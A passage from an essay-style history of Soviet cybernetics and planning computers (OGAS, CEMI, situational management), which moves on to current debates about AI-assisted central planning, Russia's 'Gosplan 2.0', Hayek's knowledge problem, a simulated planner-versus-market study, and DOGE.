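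The later figure of 800 billion documents a year is hard to believe if a document means a form or a report. Soviet officials counted about 580,000 organizations that needed computers for management, so the total would average nearly 1.4 million documents for each. The two figures may well count different things. The Moscow factory's 8,000 planning documents contained about 400,000 lines and 4 million items of data, so counting items instead of documents would multiply the total by 500 without any new paperwork. Soviet computing bureaus did measure their work in "document-lines".

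It is also unclear how computers could have caused a 200-fold increase when fewer than a tenth of industrial enterprises had a management system. Soviet paperwork was heavy. Gerovitch reports that a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start producing an ordinary flat iron. But until someone finds the original statistics, the 200-fold figure should not be used to measure what computers did.

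### "Scientific management of society"

The systems disappointed their designers, but the vocabulary of cybernetics flourished. By 1975 a Moscow book series called *Nauchnoe upravlenie obshchestvom*, or "scientific management of society", had reached its ninth volume, which included a chapter on the development of OGAS. Because *upravlenie* has a double meaning, reformers could use the phrase to say that officials should follow scientific advice, while officials could use it to say that the Party's rule was already scientific.

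Gerovitch calls such language CyberNewspeak, after the state language in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Peters shows that cybernetic terms could easily serve the existing order. "Feedback" suited the official picture of a socialist democracy in which rulers and masses responded to each other, and "noise reduction" could stand for censorship.

Fedorenko, the director of CEMI, similarly wrote that the new methods should "naturally grow into the structure of management". By his description, an ASU would improve every office without abolishing any. Meanwhile, cybernetics expanded to cover so many subjects, from transport to law, that by the 1970s little held it together except its name and an interest in computer modelling. In the 1980s "informatics" replaced it.

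### Artificial intelligence as a science of control

According to Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023), Soviet research on artificial intelligence (AI) developed alongside these systems, and most of its leaders denied that a machine could think. They asked instead whether a machine could help control something too complicated for people to manage unaided. In a 1961 story by the engineer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematicians in a stadium pass ones and zeros to each other for hours, then learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. None of them understood the sentence, so Dneprov concluded that a computer does not understand either. The American philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument in 1980.

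The Academy of Sciences set up its first council on AI in 1973 under Germogen Pospelov, a former air force general. The main theory came from Dmitry Pospelov, who shared his surname. He called it "situational management" and had in mind systems such as a seaport or a city. He argued that a computer cannot optimize a city because nobody can write down the city's purpose as a formula, which linear programming requires. He also pointed out that some of the parts of a city are people with free will.

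Dmitry Pospelov wanted the machine to describe the situation in something closer to ordinary language. His models could use values such as "very far", "quite far" and "very close", and he drew on the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin's studies of railway dispatchers. He also learned from the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin, whose circle believed that simple agents often coordinate better through local contacts than through orders from a centre. In 1984 Pospelov and a colleague published *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*, a popular book on this idea.

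In the 1980s Germogen Pospelov piloted Granite, an AI project intended to join the ministries' separate ASUs into one network and coordinate the planning bodies above them. It was meant to work with written descriptions as well as numbers, which might have helped with incompatible formats, but it would still have depended on the information the ministries chose to provide. Pospelov estimated that only about 250 people in the country worked on AI in 1986, and Kirtchik finds that the Soviet programme remained far more speculative than its American counterpart.

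### Explanations of the failure

Gerovitch argues that the reformers depended on the people they hoped to reform. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes him as saying that they wanted to change the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". The enterprise systems fit this argument well, since the managers who had something to hide also decided how far to use them. McHenry and Seymour Goodman reached a similar view in *MIS in Soviet industrial enterprise: the limits of reform from above* (1986), which describes such systems as inseparable from the society around them.

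Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, contrasts the rivalry among Soviet institutions with the well-managed state subsidies and collaboration that produced the American ARPANET. If he is right, systems inside one agency should have done better than systems that crossed agency lines. Some evidence supports this. Civil aviation had a computerized reservation system from 1972, and in Belorussia seven computer centres within light industry handled 80% of the data for that industry's 27 systems. But factories also hid reserves from their own ministries, which rivalry between ministries does not explain. Archives could help settle how much each problem mattered if they show how often ministries refused each other data and how often factories withheld it from their own superiors.

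Glushkov's admirers blame the poor results on the refusal to build the whole system. They can point to the L'vov plant, where good software could do little because it did not cover the suppliers. But a network that included the suppliers would only have recorded late deliveries unless someone was able and willing to punish those responsible. The best test would be a group of factories and suppliers sharing one system under an authority able to enforce its plans, but no large-scale Soviet case is known. Malinovsky also thought officials resented cybernetics because it based the control of society on mathematics rather than Marxism-Leninism. That may have been true in the 1950s, but it is a weak explanation for the later period, when the Party had adopted cybernetic language.

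In his earlier article, Peters doubts that Soviet cybernetics can be called a failure, since nobody knows how the country would have fared without it. This is too cautious about the computer systems, which missed their stated targets. It is a fairer point about ideas, which Rindzevičiūtė studies. She argues that decision sciences such as operations research and systems analysis quietly weakened the authoritarian notion that a leader or party could simply give society orders.

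Her main example is the mathematician Nikita Moiseev, a senior figure at the Academy's Computer Centre. In a 1970 book he wrote that no computer could keep pace with the economy in real time, that society has many changing goals that cannot be compared, and that a complex system works only if its parts have some freedom. He was careful to add that scientists only advised and that final decisions belonged to those "responsible for the country". Systems analysts also pressed agencies to share their data, because planning one industry well required figures from the others.

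This argument is compatible with the other explanations, since the same science could fail as a way to run the economy and still change how educated people thought about running it. The evidence is mostly what scientists wrote, and Rindzevičiūtė calls for more research on how much they influenced planning. Records of officials changing a decision because of a model, or of Mikhail Gorbachev's reformers drawing on Moiseev's ideas, would strengthen her case. Kirtchik found no direct role for the AI researchers' theories of control in the attempts to remake the Soviet system. By the time the Academy gave AI its own full council in 1987, reformers were turning to the market to coordinate the economy.

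## The Soviet case in current arguments about AI-run planning and government

Russian academics have proposed reviving Viktor Glushkov's OGAS, and a senior Kremlin official has announced that the planned economy is coming back. Economists elsewhere are again debating whether planners could succeed with enough computing power, this time with AI in mind, and many of them raise objections that predate computers.

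### "Gosplan 2.0" in Russia

According to Zhadovsky's *Gosplan 2.0 or the Market*, the political consultant Evgeny Minchenko coined the term "Gosplan 2.0" around 2015. Supporters of the idea think modern information technology can coordinate the plans of many industries at once. In October 2022, eight months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the upper house of the Russian parliament held a round table on it. bne IntelliNews' *Russia mulls Gosplan 2.0 Soviet state orders system* describes a scheme limited for now to the arms industry and the war.

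In 2023 scientists from leading Russian universities proposed a "digital Gosplan" based on OGAS. According to www1.ru's *Russia to create a "Digital Gosplan"*, the system would join databases that the tax and customs services, the Treasury and two ministries already run. Officials would use it to follow state orders and strategic plans in real time. The scientists planned to pilot it that year in radio electronics and car-making, and later add petrochemicals, agriculture, transport and medicine.

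This is much less than Glushkov wanted. The system would monitor orders the state had already placed, whereas his computers were supposed to work out the best plan for the whole country. Joining up existing systems is also closer to Gosplan's 1968 proposal than to the single network Glushkov designed. The sources of data are better, though, because the tax and customs services collect figures on firms they do not manage and have less reason to protect, whereas a Soviet ministry answered for the output of its own factories.

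Elena Veduta, an economist at Moscow State University, told the Russian journal *NEO* (2026) that Western sanctions could speed up a return to sovereign management based on cybernetics, with a mathematical model of the economy at its core. She would judge the results by people's real incomes rather than by GDP.

At a discussion about higher education in April 2026, Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration and former economy minister, spoke of a "return and reincarnation of the planned economy at its best", in the translation printed by Charter 97's *Putin Aide Says Planned Economy Is Returning To Russia* (2026). He used the taxi app as evidence. Harici's *Russia revives planned economy principles through digitalization, says presidential aide* (2026), which draws on a TASS news agency report, quotes him as saying that passengers can no longer choose the driver or the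 price, and that if the system sets a fare of 428 rubles, they pay it.

A taxi app replaces haggling with calculation, but the company calculates fares for its own profit, drivers have no compulsory annual target, and passengers can use other transport. This is closer to CEMI's calculated prices, although CEMI wanted to derive those from a plan for the whole economy.

Oreshkin's other remarks suggest that he was mostly talking about platforms. Interfax's *Digital platforms will enter all spheres where transactions occur* (2026) reports his prediction, earlier in April, that platforms would spread wherever people make transactions, including healthcare and education. In November he said that the state should not take over the role of business. He also wanted platforms to compete, which a Soviet-style planner would have had no use for. According to the Russian news agency Prime (2026), he wanted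 the state to maintain this competition to prevent "platform feudalism".

Zhadovsky sets out four features of the Soviet economy: compulsory production plans, central supply of resources, state-set prices and a state monopoly on foreign trade. He finds only slow and partial movement toward them. Nationalized firms still sign commercial contracts and advertise, and control of them tends to pass to loyal members of the elite rather than to the state. Sanctions give the government a reason not to monopolize foreign trade, since a single state importer would be an easy target. Because labour was scarce, wages rose by 56% from 2022 to 2024, while prices rose by 32%. Even arms factories have to attract workers with higher pay.

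He also points out that Russia's public budget is 37.2% of GDP, compared with 57.1% in France. That is weak evidence, because a government can spend a great deal on pensions without telling any factory what to make. His more useful point is that Russian state companies cannot fully control even their own subsidiaries, so a central computer model's plans would be about as hard to carry out as Gosplan's were. The economist Konstantin Ordov (2026), writing in the newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty*, likewise notes that talk of a return to planning is growing, and maintains that the civilian economy needs markets.

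### The argument that planners lacked only computing power

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners in a socialist economy could not calculate which use of machines and materials was worth most, because these goods would have no real prices without private owners buying and selling them. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising them where there was a shortage and lowering them where there was a surplus.

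Lange returned to the subject in an essay published in 1967, where he proposed putting the equations on a computer and wrote that "we shall obtain the solution in less than a second". Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) reproduces the passage, in which Lange also describes the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. CEMI never had the computers to test his claim, but if he was right, Soviet planning failed partly because it came too early.

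Later writers updated the argument as computers improved. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell proposed detailed planning in physical units, with computers balancing each industry's inputs and outputs (Fernández Salguero, 2026, *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*). Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, which opposes the idea, collects the current versions. Some optimists expect AI to process information as well as markets do, which is Lange's argument applied to more powerful computers. Others expect it to capture the knowledge in people's judgment, to simulate competition without actual competitors, or to replace the human participants altogether. These last three versions go beyond Lange because they would have AI supply the information that he took for granted.

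The computing part of the argument became stronger in November 2026, when OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that its AI had found. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimization. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan had already published an efficient algorithm in 1979, but its number of steps grows with the number of digits in the data. The new algorithm's limit on arithmetic steps depends only on how many products and resources the problem contains.

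This answers the objection that nobody could solve the equations in a reasonable time, which was already the weakest objection to planning. Fernández Salguero's program balanced a simulated economy of 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. A real economy has far more products, and optimizing it is harder than balancing it, but faster algorithms help with both problems. They don't correct false data, such as the hidden steel in the earlier example.

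### The knowledge problem

In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planners could never collect the data Lange's method required. Much of what matters in an economy is local, changes quickly, and exists only as habits or hunches that people cannot put into words. Prices let people act on such knowledge without reporting it to anyone. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economize without learning why.

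Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, apply this argument to AI. They set aside whether socialist aims are good and argue that computers could not achieve them, because Lange mistook a problem of knowledge for a problem of computation. In their view, people discover what things cost and what customers want through competition, and no computer can replace that process. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* makes a similar distinction between knowledge and data. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* extends the objection to large language models, and argues that people who think these models have made Hayek obsolete misunderstand what kind of knowledge the models contain.

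Suppose a factory could make a lighter plough. No database records how many farmers would pay extra for it, because none of them has seen one. A private firm can risk its own money making a few. A planning office could also make a few and count the sales, and AI might help it choose which ideas to try, but it is harder to say who would pay for failed experiments and who would have a reason to stop them. Boettke and Candela are therefore more convincing about the incentives that competition creates than about any fixed limit on what a computer can learn.

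Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, take the other side. They model a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. All three can put effort into the business, but no contract can specify how much. Each works harder when they will get a larger share of the resulting gains, and the shares depend on who owns the cafés.

The model compares two quantities. Coordination multiplies the return on effort by λ when headquarters directs both cafés together. A manager who owns a café and runs it alone keeps a fraction α of the return that the same effort would bring in partnership with headquarters. If that partnership return is 1, the parts of a manager's incentive that differ between the two arrangements are:

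- Headquarters owns both cafés: λ/6
- Each manager owns one café: 1/6 + α/2

Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when λ > 1 + 3α. For example, if a manager could keep a fifth of the return alone (α = 0.2), coordination would have to raise the return by more than 60%. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be better even below this threshold.

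Hayek's point applies when a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood. If the manager cannot pass that knowledge on, owning the building gives headquarters no extra incentive and weakens the manager's, so local ownership is better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI changes this by turning such knowledge into data that headquarters can own, so that central ownership is better again. Their example is Walmart, where analysts can now use sales records to detect surplus stock or local tastes that once only a shopkeeper would have noticed. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find the early evidence largely consistent with this.

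Their argument weakens Hayek's, but mainly for knowledge that somebody already has and for organizations the size of a firm. Walmart buys its goods at market prices and loses customers when it guesses wrong, and a planner for the whole economy would have neither source of correction. The Soviet record also shows a problem missing from the model. The spare steel in a factory's warehouse was easy to describe and count, but the manager stood to lose by reporting it. Cameras and sensors could count it today, if someone had the authority to install them and a reason to keep their readings accurate.

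Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralized economic power can lead to centralized political power. The economist Daron Acemoglu made this his main objection in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. Even if AI could do all the data collection and computing that markets do, which he doubts, he would worry about the authority that controlled it. He cites the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu writes that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible.

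The example shows that good data will not protect people from a ruler who means them harm. But it involves only one crop and does not show that Moscow knew enough to run the rest of the economy well. A supporter of democratic planning could also reply that voters would choose the aims, but this works only if voters could still remove planners who controlled everyone's jobs and supplies. Acemoglu thinks markets face the same danger because Google and Microsoft are also centralizing information, and he wants regulation to keep it dispersed.

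### A simulated contest

Fernández Salguero's 2026 study compares a planner with two kinds of market in the same computer program. Each artificial economy has 150 industries, ten regions and 140 firms. A table, A, lists how much of every product each industry uses per unit of output. Total output x must satisfy x = Ax + d, where Ax is what the industries use up and d is what final users want.

The planner uses demand figures with an average error of about 3%, solves this equation and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms adjust output to expected profits over ten rounds, and prices rise wherever there is a shortage. The "meta-market" has smoother prices and larger reserves. A scoring function then adds up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and violations of rights, so a lower score is better.

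| Result | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, first ten economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Mean loss, five held-back economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Mean loss, 100 further economies | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |
| Essential demand unmet after a fuel shock | 7.7% | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The planner had the lowest average loss in every economy. It also did best in five cases where an automated search looked for conditions under which it would not, although each search took only 18 steps. Fernández Salguero nevertheless denies that the results show planning is better in reality, and gives reasons that are hard to dispute.

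The program assigns firms to industries at random. With 140 firms and 150 industries, the expected number of industries with no firm is 150 × (149/150)^140, or about 59. An audit of one typical economy found 61. No firm can enter these industries later, while the planner supplies all 150. The program also sets the planner's rights violations to zero in advance. The scoring function counts all of the planner's output as available to final users, even though other industries would use up part of it. The fuel shock mainly tests a rule that requires the planner to meet 94% of essential demand where capacity allows, and the markets have no such rule. One flaw favours the markets, because their firms never have to buy the inputs listed in the table.

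A separate experiment on false reporting bears more directly on Soviet planning. The program simulates 1,500 users who either report their needs truthfully or exaggerate them by 15% to 140%. An audit catches 91% of the exaggerations, and the penalties make lying unprofitable. But the audit depends on an independent and fairly accurate estimate of each user's true need, which the program supplies, whereas Soviet planners got most of their figures from the enterprises they were trying to check.

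The simulation cannot test Boettke and Candela's claim about discovery either, because it includes innovation only as a penalty in the score and does not simulate invention. Despite the study's title, it also does not model polycentric planning, in which several partly independent centres share the work. Fernández Salguero recommends a version in which firms can enter new industries, planners and markets face the same production limits, and the numbers come from real economic data. A win for the planner under those conditions would be much better evidence for Lange's side.

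### DOGE and two kinds of cybernetics

The political scientist Henry Farrell has compared Soviet cybernetics with DOGE, the drive led by Elon Musk to cut and automate the US federal administration. In their paper "AI as Social Technology", he and Cosma Shalizi argue that speculation about human-level AI helped to inspire DOGE, alongside many other causes. They criticize the view that a bureaucracy exists to carry out the leader's programme and that its main fault is the failure of its lower levels to do so. On that view, AI looks like a replacement for officials who resist.

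Farrell develops the comparison in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post on his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. He writes that other people who want more effective government would trust officials with more freedom. They want information to travel between the top and the bottom so that the goals themselves can change as people understand a problem better. He suspects that the two approaches differ much as Soviet cybernetics, which aimed to plan everything, differed from the management cybernetics of the British consultant Stafford Beer, but adds that establishing this would take much more work.

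Beer's best-known project was Cybersyn, which he designed for Salvador Allende's government in Chile in the early 1970s. Fernández Salguero describes it as a feedback system that collected almost immediate reports from factories and used statistics to detect unusual figures. It passed selected problems to higher levels and left the decisions to people. Under OGAS, by contrast, computers in Moscow would have calculated the plan.

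The comparison with DOGE fits the Soviet hope for central control but fits the Soviet reformers less well. Glushkov was an outsider who asked ministers to give up power and lost, while Musk had the president's support. Glushkov also wanted to build an expensive new institution before moving clerks into other work. Nikita Moiseev, who wanted the parts of a system to have some freedom, was close to Beer's position. Beer was working for a government that was nationalizing industry, so his cybernetics was not opposed to state control as such.

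The AI industry had a similar argument in November 2026, with no obvious link to Soviet ideas. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge.

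Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.
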